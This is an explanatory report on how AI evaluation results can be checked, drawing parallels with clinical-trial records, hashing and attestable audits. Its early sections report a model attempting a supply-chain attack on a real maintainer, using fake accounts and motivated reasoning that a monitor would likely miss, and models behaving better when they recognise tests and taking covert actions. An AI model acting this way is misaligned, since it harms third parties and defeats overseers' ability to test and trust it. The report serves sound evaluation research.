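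Across all of Apollo's tests, the signs appeared in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Forkast, a news site, reports 16% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 figures differ so much that they probably come from different versions or sets of tests, and neither should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

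Evaluators respond differently to signs that a model knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one third-party evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. Publishing separate results for attempts with and without signs of awareness would usually be more useful, as long as the evaluator explains that the second group may include undetected awareness.

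### The AI Security Institute's July incident

During the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, most of the unauthorized actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 runs with such actions out of 43. In the worst one, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software it relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a real public project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who runs the project into accepting it. The institute found no resulting harm.

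Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". If it really believed the project was part of the exercise, the attack might have been an understandable mistake. UK AISI tested that explanation in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

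#### Replaying the attack

The researchers used compaction to summarize the model's work up to just before the attack, and removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue while another program, with no internet access, imitated the replies of real websites. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

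With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 attempts, where "continued" means it either prepared an attack or carried one out. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as low as 88%.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in 3 of 25 attempts. A clear prohibition evidently helped a great deal but didn't always work. The test might have gone better if the prohibition had been in the original instructions, where developers normally put such limits.

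Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers keep one. In 12% of answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment, although that was the correct year. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to its details.

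The replay makes an innocent mistake much less plausible. It also shows that an evaluator can't find out how a model will act just by asking it. Five other models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

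#### Testing other models

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an outsider's software offered a tempting but forbidden route.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking | Reasoning stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
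| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because the model mostly stopped when the attack looked too difficult. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because its reasoning usually treated the whole environment as fake. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 attempts.

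Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5. They also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the later models had become safer or better at recognizing this kind of test.

They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible because models sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

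### How well models recognize tests

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families.

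These scores measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted while working. Using a fixed set of questions also understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08, and how test-like a real transcript looked depended partly on the writing style of the model that produced it.

In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did (the correlation stayed below 0.19). The absence of such signs is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't detected a test. The internal signal, however, may partly reflect the difference between exam questions and casual chat, which a model could detect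 without inferring that it is being tested.

Other researchers are trying to reduce models' awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) identifies phrases that make small models more or less likely to recognize a test. Its method changed the models' behavior on about 71% of 200 prompts that had produced high awareness. These models all had under 14 billion parameters. Larger models seem to rely more on the overall situation, so changing a few phrases may affect them less.

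### Can behavioral tests show that a dangerous trait is absent?

Many researchers doubt it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A behavioral test shows only what a model did in the situations tested.
2. Models can often tell tests from real use.
3. A model with a dangerous trait might hide it when it recognizes a test.
4. Such a model could then produce the same results as a harmless one.
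5. Good results therefore can't show that the trait is absent.

Premise 1 is true of any test, including a drug trial. Li and colleagues' results support premise 2, although even the best model made mistakes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the best evidence for premise 3, an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed o3's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions, such as concealing important information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of being tested made o3 behave better, but it only partly hid the tendency, because o3 still took covert actions quite often while aware.

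The conclusion follows if "show" means "prove". But release decisions rarely depend on proof, so it is more useful to ask how much a good result should reassure anyone. Suppose a dangerous model recognizes a share *a* of tests and behaves well in all of them, and misbehaves in a share *m* of the rest. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all *n* of them is:

(1 − (1 − *a*) × *m*)ⁿ

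If a dangerous model recognizes 80% of the tests (*a*), misbehaves on 10% of those it doesn't recognize (*m*), and takes 100 tests (*n*), it passes them all about 13% of the time. An evaluator who initially put the probability that the model was dangerous at 10% could lower it to about 1.5% after a clean record. If the model recognizes 99% of the tests, it passes them all about 90% of the time, and the evaluator could lower the probability only to about 9%. The evaluator therefore needs some estimate of *a* to judge how much evidence a clean record provides.

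#### Four replies

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated coding work that models could tell from real coding work only slightly better than chance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that this method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model, which might attempt it only when confident of success. Realism can also conflict with containment, and the institute stopped giving models internet access by default after the July incident.

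Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, which is how Apollo got its 52% figure and how Mythos 5's excuses were found. But an AI monitor reading the same reasoning may accept the excuses. After an earlier incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed the behavior because the reasoning made it look legitimate.

Internal measurements can pick up awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they showed unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehavior increased. Suppression is the nearest AI equivalent of an ambulatory monitor, because it lets the evaluator observe the model while it is less aware of the test. But it can also damage a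 model. Heidari and colleagues found that altering internal signals too strongly made one model return empty answers.

The last approach is to look at actual use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply in each. The requests were real, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remain even when a new model rewrites several of the last messages. Developers can also search their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. Most of the records the paper names came from testing and training, so the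 search provides little evidence about how models behave when customers use them.

Fewer incidents may not show that a model behaves the same way outside tests, either. After reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but if good and bad behavior both count against a model, behavior alone can't clear it of suspicion. METR says checking for learned evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

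#### What an outside evaluator can do

| Check | Access needed | Can an outside evaluator do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run realistic tests, or ask the model to tell tests from real use | Ordinary access to the model | Yes |
| Read the reasoning | Full reasoning, not a summary | Yes, if the developer provides it |
| Edit the reasoning, or train in a belief about the test | Control over the reasoning, or permission to train the model | Only with special access |
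| Measure or suppress awareness internally | The model's internal activity, and tools to change it | Only with special access |
| Search records of actual use | The developer's logs | Rarely, so the developer usually has to search |

If the developer has published the weights, an evaluator with enough computing power can do everything in the table except search the logs. For closed models, evaluators are more often getting access to the reasoning. METR and Apollo have had it for their tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, and the AI Security Institute had access to the full reasoning of every model in its October study.

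Apollo Research wants developers to give outside evaluators the same tools they use, including any that suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo's own work would benefit from this, but the request is reasonable when a developer cites results from those tools to justify a release. Without the tools, an outside evaluator can report that the model passed its tests but has to take the developer's word on whether it would have passed without recognizing them.

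## Tracing reported results back to the original records

A model can behave naturally throughout a test and still get the wrong score, because a program or a person has to turn its behavior into a number. Home blood pressure readings carry a similar risk, since several people and computer systems may copy a reading before it reaches FDA, and any of them can introduce an error. FDA therefore expects sponsors to be able to trace a number in their results back to its original record.

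### From the patient's home to the sponsor's database

In its 2024 guidance, FDA asks sponsors to describe where the data originate and how they reach the sponsor, either in the data management plan or in another trial document. Sponsors can show this in a diagram that runs from creation to final storage. The description should also cover the technology that collects data remotely and list the companies that collect, handle or manage the data.

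For each visit, the study records should show whether it took place in person or by video, where and when it happened, and which person, device or computer system produced the data. FDA calls that source the data originator. The sponsor keeps a list of authorized originators, which makes an entry from any other source easy to spot.

Inspectors and data managers commonly judge the records themselves by five principles known as ALCOA. These principles also suit the transcript of an AI test.

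| Principle | Meaning | Home blood pressure reading | AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who or what produced it | The nurse's login and the cuff's serial number | The model version and the person who started the run |
| Legible | Other people can read and understand it, even years later | Clear units, no private abbreviations | A file format that outsiders can open |
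| Contemporaneous | Someone made the record when the event happened | The nurse enters the reading during the visit | The software saves each step as it occurs |
| Original | It is the first record or a certified copy | The reading in the cuff's memory | The complete log, not a summary |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | 152 over 94, not 125 over 94 | The log shows the commands that actually ran |

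For electronic records, the federal regulation 21 CFR Part 11 also requires an audit trail, a secure log in which the computer automatically notes the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. The organization has to keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA inspect and copy it. Electronic notes of a live video call with a participant count as electronic records, but the call itself doesn't.

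Suppose a nurse from a home-visit company sees a participant on 3 March. She takes the participant's blood pressure after the five-minute rest the protocol requires. The cuff shows 152 over 94 and stores the result. She then mistypes 152 as 125 in the electronic case report form on a tablet. The form saves the number with her login, the time, and a note that the visit took place in person at the participant's home.

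That evening she notices the mistake, changes 125 to 152 and gives a reason. The audit trail holds both numbers, both times and her explanation. The investigator reviews the form, the sponsor's database imports the reading, and a statistician's program averages it with thousands of others. If an inspector later asks about that participant, the sponsor can trace the reading back from the final dataset to the form, its audit trail and the cuff's memory.

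The route is longer if a local doctor takes the reading. The doctor may send a report by fax or secure email, and the investigator's staff then type it into the form. Under EMA's text of Annex 2, the trial needs arrangements for how such doctors share their data and keep the records, for instance as certified copies.

If the nurse had never noticed her mistake, a monitor could have found it by comparing the form with the cuff. But if the cuff was too small for the participant's arm, both would show the same wrong number. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of published studies, makes the general point that data can match their source perfectly and still be incorrect.

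### How many errors does source checking find?

Source data verification means comparing reported data with the source records, item by item. Sponsors traditionally did this for most of the data in a trial, which required expensive site visits. In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014), Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues examined what this spending achieved in 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors.

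All forms of checking together changed only 3.7% of the data that sites had entered. Source data verification changed a median of 1.1%, roughly a third of the corrections. It changed more in cancer trials (2.7%) and less in studies of how the body handles a drug (0.5%).

The researchers couldn't see why someone had changed a value, so they relied on timing. They credited verification with any correction that site staff made while a question from the monitor was open. They also counted corrections made within a set period after the monitor had checked that visit, unless another kind of query explained them. This probably credits verification with some changes that would have happened anyway. They also couldn't separate important data from trivial data, though one wrong date of death may matter more than a hundred misspelled medicines.

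Sheetz and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of verified and unverified data from a single trial. The corrections affected one secondary analysis but not the main conclusions. The monitors verified everything but still missed four ineligible patients.

More recent evidence comes from I-SPY COVID, a trial of treatments for severe COVID-19 with 1,111 patients. The pandemic kept monitors out of hospitals, so staff completed a short daily checklist for each patient, and some hospitals sent laboratory results to the trial's database automatically. Nobody did source data verification while the trial was enrolling, but one of the funders insisted on it after the treatment arms had closed.

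Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* that checkers went through 23% of the forms and changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36%. The checkers moved the day of recovery in nine cases and added two adverse events, but no patient's classification as dead, recovered or neither changed. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 49 hours and $4,900 per changed field.

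Both groups had a reason to favor less checking. Most of Sheetz's coauthors worked for drug companies that pay for monitoring, and Abbasi's team was defending its own trial. But their results are similar, and they fit the common-sense view that trained people copy numbers fairly well. Death and recovery are hard to record wrongly, though, so a trial that depends on subtle ratings might have shown more errors.

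In an AI test, software usually saves the transcript and adds up the scores, so copying errors should be even rarer than in clinical trials. An evaluator would learn little from comparing the total in the report with the total in the log, and more from reading the transcript to check whether the score is right. The medical version of this check is what Sheetz and colleagues call source data review, in which a monitor reads the original records to see whether staff followed the protocol and documented their work properly.

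### Surgisphere

A third study shows what happens when nobody can check the original records. Published in The Lancet in May 2020, it suggested that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19, made patients more likely to die. The data belonged to Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had collected electronic health records from hospitals around the world.

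French regulators stopped trials of the drug from enrolling new patients. Meanwhile, outside researchers noticed oddities in the paper, including more deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded. *COVID-19 therapeutics*, a history of the episode, recounts that The Lancet warned readers on 2 June that the study faced serious scientific questions. Within days, some of the authors retracted it because they couldn't complete an independent audit of the data. A paper in the New England Journal of Medicine was retracted in the same way, and *Open science saves lives* lists both among retractions that followed concerns about possible fabrication.

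An April 2020 preprint (a paper posted before peer review) had already used the same database to support a different drug, ivermectin. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the preprint reported that 0.7% of COVID-19 patients who took ivermectin died, compared with 18.6% of those who didn't. Real treatments seldom produce a difference that large.

On 5 June, the researchers running RECOVERY, a large randomized trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths in hospital patients. Doctors therefore lost little by giving up on the drug, but only by luck. Nobody could tell from the Surgisphere papers whether the drug worked, because no outsider could establish whether the patients existed.

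Checking every entry, then, seems not to be worth the effort, but a sponsor must be able to produce the record behind any entry that someone asks about. Similarly, it is often enough for an AI evaluator to read a sample of its transcripts. But if it can't show the transcripts to anybody, readers can't check its results, even if it is completely honest, just as the journals couldn't check Surgisphere's data.

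### FDA's change for medical devices

On 15 December 2025, FDA announced that sponsors of certain device submissions would no longer always have to provide identifiable data on individual patients when they used real-world evidence (conclusions drawn from real-world data). Reviewers would judge the strength of the evidence in each application.

FDA argued that its old approach had made most large databases impractical to use, including cancer registries, insurance claims and networks of hospital records. Since 2016, it had authorized more than 250 devices with the help of real-world evidence, but the rate had leveled off. Applications for only 35 drugs, biologics or vaccines had included such evidence.

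In the final guidance, FDA asks for more than the announcement might suggest. It still wants sponsors to try to get data on each participant. A sponsor that can't get these data should name whoever can see them, consider whether that organization could give them directly to FDA, and explain how the gap affects the evidence. FDA recommends an audit trail from the "first instance", meaning the data as the sponsor first received them. If others had already processed the data, the sponsor should find out as much as it can about what they did.

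McGonigle (2026), in *FDA updates guidance on real world evidence for medical devices*, argues that the change doesn't lower scientific standards. He works for IQVIA, which sells health data and research services and would benefit from wider use of both. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Awash in Data* (2026), notes that FDA also intends to consider a similar change for drugs and biologics, and takes this as a sign that a broader policy shift could be coming. FDA's commissioner at an earlier time and 14 colleagues were more cautious, warning that limitations in source data could lead to flawed conclusions, according to FDAnews' *Califf and 14 FDA Officials Seek to Temper Real-World Evidence Expectations*.

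If the database omits only patients' names, a reviewer can still look for impossible values and rerun the analysis. It is harder to spot a patient who appears twice after visiting two hospitals, a problem FDA describes in the guidance. If the sponsor can get only totals, such as 300 complications among 10,000 patients, the reviewer can make almost none of these checks.

The change seems reasonable for a registry like the National Cancer Institute's, which many researchers use and whose managers FDA can question. It would be dangerous for a database whose owner won't show anyone the records. FDA can still reject such evidence, since it has promised only to consider it. For drugs and biologics, the agency has so far only asked for ideas on how sponsors could submit patient-level data more easily, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*.

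Sending data directly to the regulator could also help with AI tests. A developer may not want an outside evaluator to keep its model's full reasoning, and the evaluator may not want the developer to see its private tasks. Each could send its part of the record to a government body, which could then check the complete record.

### What an AI evaluation file should contain

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep most of the records that a checker would need.

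| Item | What to keep | What a checker can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Everything the model received, wrote and did in every attempt | Whether an apparent failure really was one |
| Exact configuration | Model version, company serving it, harness, prompts, reasoning effort, token budget and safeguards | Whether the setup matches the claim in the report |
| Scorer output | The score for each attempt and, if a language model did the grading, a log of its work | Whether grading errors changed the total |
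| Excluded runs | Attempts that don't count toward the score, with reasons, and the settings that the evaluator tried and dropped | Whether the evaluator kept only convenient results |
| Code version | The commit hash, a string that identifies one exact version of the software | Whether someone changed the test partway through |

The network also wants each log labeled as coming from debugging, development or the final test. Without labels, a checker who finds 300 transcripts behind a report of 100 attempts can't tell whether the other 200 were practice runs or unwelcome results.

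Excluded attempts need particular care because there is often a plausible reason to exclude them. Suppose an evaluator makes 110 attempts and drops 10 in which the connection failed. This is harmless if the failures were random. But if the connection failed because the model was downloading large attack tools, the evaluator may have discarded the attempts in which the model was closest to succeeding. The evaluator should write its exclusion rules before the test and report the score with and without the excluded attempts.

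Transcripts are also usually ordinary files that staff can edit after the test. To make such edits detectable, the evaluator can compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and send the hashes to the developer or a regulator on the day of the test. The recipient can then check whether a file has changed since, which is part of what a Part 11 audit trail makes possible. A hash can't show that the transcript was truthful in the first place, and proving which model produced it takes other methods.

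An investigator in a drug trial generally has to keep records for two years after FDA approves the drug. AI models are replaced faster than drugs, but people can keep using a model with published weights indefinitely. An evaluator should keep its records for as long as anyone relies on its report.

### What published reports include

Published reports contain much less than this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, describes gaps in the reports that developers publish with their models. Some developers wrote that a model scored above the human average without clearly stating how expert the humans were. Others gave no human comparison, even where it would have been highly relevant.

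Following OpenAI's May 2026 recommendations for outside evaluators would fill many of these gaps. OpenAI recommends that reports state the claim, the kind of tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results, as far as security and confidentiality allow. It also recommends that reports show which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified and why. Those decisions can change results substantially. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half after people reviewed the runs.

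OpenAI's list doesn't include the transcripts, the commit hash or the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. The network wants evaluators to keep these records but doesn't require them to publish any. Readers of a report that followed both sets of advice would learn a great deal about the test but couldn't check any individual attempt.

FDA normally receives a drug trial's data for each participant, and its inspectors can go to the hospital to see the patients' charts. It therefore doesn't depend on the journal article, which doesn't include those charts. Most people who rely on an AI evaluation have only the equivalent of the article.

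An evaluator could publish a table with one row for each attempt, showing the task number, the score, the tokens used, why the attempt ended and whether it counted toward the total. Readers could then recalculate the result and see how many failures came from refusals or exhausted budgets. Because some transcripts contain working attacks and all of them reveal the tasks, the evaluator would not publish them but would keep them for the developer, a regulator or an auditor who agrees to protect them.

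### Can repeating the test replace the records?

An AI test is much easier to repeat than a drug trial. If an independent checker reruns a random sample of tasks and gets similar results, the evaluator is much less likely to have invented the numbers or reported only its best attempts. The checker can do this without trusting the evaluator's records.

Random variation limits what a small rerun can show, because a model may complete a task once and fail it the next time. According to the network, this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, partly because of how the company serving the model groups requests.

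Suppose a checker reruns 20 of the 100 intrusion tasks and raises an alarm if the model completes five or more. If the reported rate of 12% is right, the chance of a false alarm is about 8%. If the true rate is 24%, twice what the evaluator reported, the checker will miss the problem about 46% of the time because the model will complete four or fewer tasks. A sample of 20 can therefore expose a very large error in the reported rate, but it can't reliably detect that the true rate is double the reported one.

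Repeating particular tasks gives more information. If the model has a 50% chance of completing a task, it will fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. The checker could therefore rerun each of the 12 successes five times, which would cost $12,000 at $200 an attempt. Even if all 12 were genuine, there would be about a 32% chance that at least one never recurred, so the checker should read the transcript before accusing anyone.

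The cost is modest in this example but rises quickly for tasks that need 100 million tokens. A study of whether a model helps human volunteers is nearly as hard to repeat as a drug trial.

Evaluators keep some tasks private so that they don't end up in a model's training data, and each additional checker could leak them. One compromise is for the checker to choose the tasks at random and watch while the evaluator runs them on its own computers.

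Sometimes nobody can repeat the test because the model is no longer available. Developers retire old models, and the export controls of June 2026 removed two of Anthropic's from public access overnight. Even when a model is available, the network warns that different companies can serve it with materially different capabilities, so a rerun may fail because of how the model was served, not because the original report was wrong. In these cases, the transcripts may be the only good evidence left.

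A rerun also repeats any fault in the test itself. Suppose the scoring program accepts only an exact match for the hidden flag, and the model puts a period after it. The program will mark the correct answer wrong in both runs, so the results will agree. Someone has to read the transcripts to find that kind of error.

### How many of the 88 failures to read

In the running example, the model completed 12 of 100 intrusion tasks and failed 88, and the developer will add stronger safeguards if its success rate could be 20% or more. If the scoring program wrongly marked some successes as failures, the evaluator wants to know how many of the 88 transcripts to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

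If the program made five such errors and the evaluator reads 39 transcripts at random, 49 remain unread. The evaluator misses the problem only if all five errors are among those 49. The probability of this is:

49/88 × 48/87 × 47/86 × 46/85 × 45/84 ≈ 0.049

The first fraction is the chance that one particular error is in the unread pile. Each later fraction is the chance that another error is there too, given that the previous ones are. The evaluator therefore has about a 95.1% chance of finding at least one error. Reading 38 transcripts would give 94.6%, so 39 is the smallest number that reaches 95%.

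If there is only one error, the chance of missing it is the share of transcripts left unread, (88 − *n*)/88, where *n* is the number the evaluator reads. Reading 83 leaves a 5.7% chance of missing it and reading 84 leaves 4.5%, so the evaluator needs to read 84.

How many transcripts to read depends on how many errors would change the decision. Five more successes would raise the score to 17 out of 100, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 11% to 26%, but a single extra success would be enough to move the upper end past the developer's threshold. Finding no errors in 39 transcripts wouldn't be enough, because the rest could easily contain four, which would raise the score to 16 and the upper end to about 24%. Checking for a single error would require reading 84 of the 88 failures, so the evaluator should read them all, as well as the 12 successes, which may include shortcuts.

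A sample would be enough if the result were further from the threshold. Suppose the model had completed only 3 tasks. If there were five errors among the 97 failures, reading 43 of the failures would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. An evaluator who found none could be fairly confident that there were at most four. Correcting four errors would raise the total to 7 successes, and the upper end of the interval would still be about 14%.

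These figures assume that the reader always recognizes an error. If the reader overlooks one in five, the chance of catching at least one of five errors by reading 39 transcripts drops from 95% to about 89%. Two people could read the same transcripts independently, or a language model could read all of them and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

Before reading the transcripts, evaluators can also use a simple program to search all 88 for the hidden flag. A failed attempt in which the model had found the flag deserves a close look. The search takes minutes, but it won't detect a task that was impossible because of a missing file. Evaluators can still read a random sample to estimate how many errors the search missed. If they find even one, they should read the rest, because the result is so close to the threshold.

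## Confirming that the model tested is the model released

The score applies only to the model tested, even if someone reads all 100 transcripts and confirms the 12 successes. The developer may release a slightly different model. Drug companies face the same problem when they test tablets from one factory and sell tablets from another.

### How medicine ties results to a product

When a distributor ships a trial drug straight to participants' homes, the investigator remains responsible for it. Under the rules that FDA restates in its 2024 guidance, the investigator must authorize each release, ensure that the participant receives the drug, and document the return or disposal of any that is unused. The sponsor should describe how the packaging will protect the drug in transit, for example by controlling its temperature. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, if a participant's blood pressure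 doesn't fall, these records help show whether the drug didn't work or never arrived.

After a manufacturing change, the company has to show that its trial results still apply. This is hardest for biologics, which come from living cells, because a new factory can alter the molecule slightly. ICH's 2004 guideline Q5E describes comparability studies, in which the company compares batches from before and after the change on properties such as structure, purity and potency. If the batches are highly similar, and the company has good reason to think the remaining differences won't affect safety or effectiveness, it doesn't repeat the clinical trials. Otherwise it may need animal studies or another clinical study.

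Software changes much more often than factories do. For medical devices that use AI, FDA lets companies get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
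- an assessment of their impact

For a program that detects irregular heartbeats from a wrist sensor, the plan might say that the company will retrain the program every year on new recordings, that each new version must detect at least 95% of the irregular heartbeats in a fixed test set, and that the main risk is more false alarms in older patients. FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing application. The company can then make those changes without applying again.

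FDA issued the final guidance on 18 August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A plan like this requires the company to predict what an update will do. That is realistic for a heartbeat detector, which does one task, but much less so for a general-purpose model, because another round of training may improve skills that nobody was trying to improve.

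### How a score comes loose from the released model

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights. Its announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put Meta in second place, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released.

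The announcement mentioned the experimental version, but many readers missed it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference between the two versions clearer. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

The votes were real, and the score was probably accurate for the model tested. Outsiders could discover the mismatch because they had the released model's weights and could see that its answers looked different from the tested model's. They would have had less evidence if the released model had been closed.

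A test result may also not apply to the released model for less obvious reasons. Evaluators often receive a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development, and the developer keeps training the model after testing begins. The released model may then be more capable than the one they tested.

Evaluators may also test with safeguards switched off, as the AI Security Institute did in the July 2026 tests that OpenAI described. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it doesn't show how well the released product refuses harmful requests, so evaluators should report results with and without safeguards separately. If the developer publishes the weights, the result without safeguards matters more, because anyone can run the model without the developer's filters.

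Two copies of the same weights can behave differently if the developer changes the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) or the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A developer can also update a model after release without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the provider may not regard this as a substitution, because in its view it has served the same model throughout.

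### Ways to bind a score to a model

#### Hashing the weights

The kind of hash that exposes edits to a transcript can also expose changes to a model's weights. The developer computes the hash of the files it gives the evaluator, and the evaluator prints it in the report. At release, someone hashes the files on the developer's servers and compares the result with the hash in the report.

A match shows that the files are identical, because the chance of two different files sharing a 256-bit hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Hashing is also quick. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 GB, which a computer could hash in about 13 minutes at 1 GB per second.

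The developer should also hash the system prompt, the safeguards and the reasoning setting, which the hash of the weights doesn't cover. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because storing the weights in a different number format changes the hash completely even if the model behaves almost the same. The biggest gap is that customers who use a closed model over the internet can't hash its weights themselves, as they could with published weights, so they have only the developer's word that its servers are running the hashed files.

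#### Signed results from secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the owner of the computer can't read. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to connect a test score to the model that customers later use:

1. The secure area starts from a published software image, and the processor signs a statement identifying it.
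2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature, then upload encrypted weights, test code and questions. Neither can see the other's files.
3. The test runs inside the secure area. The processor signs a record linking the score to hashes of the weights, code and questions, and the record goes into a public log.
4. After release, the developer runs the model in secure hardware as well. The software there checks the weights against the log, and each answer comes with a signature that the customer can verify.

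The signatures show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test and that the same model produced a later answer, but not that the test was any good. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from more than one vendor, but then a flaw in any vendor's hardware could leak the weights. Their design releases only a single overall result, so outsiders couldn't check the transcripts for scoring errors.

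The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so generating a million tokens would take more than six days. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as similar processors without the secure mode. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the price it gives for ordinary processors without the secure mode. At the paper's GPU price of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the full system cost nearly 50 times as much.

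The researchers also had to use a compressed, 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B because memory was limited. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU. If a developer had released the full model, the signed score would therefore have been misleading.

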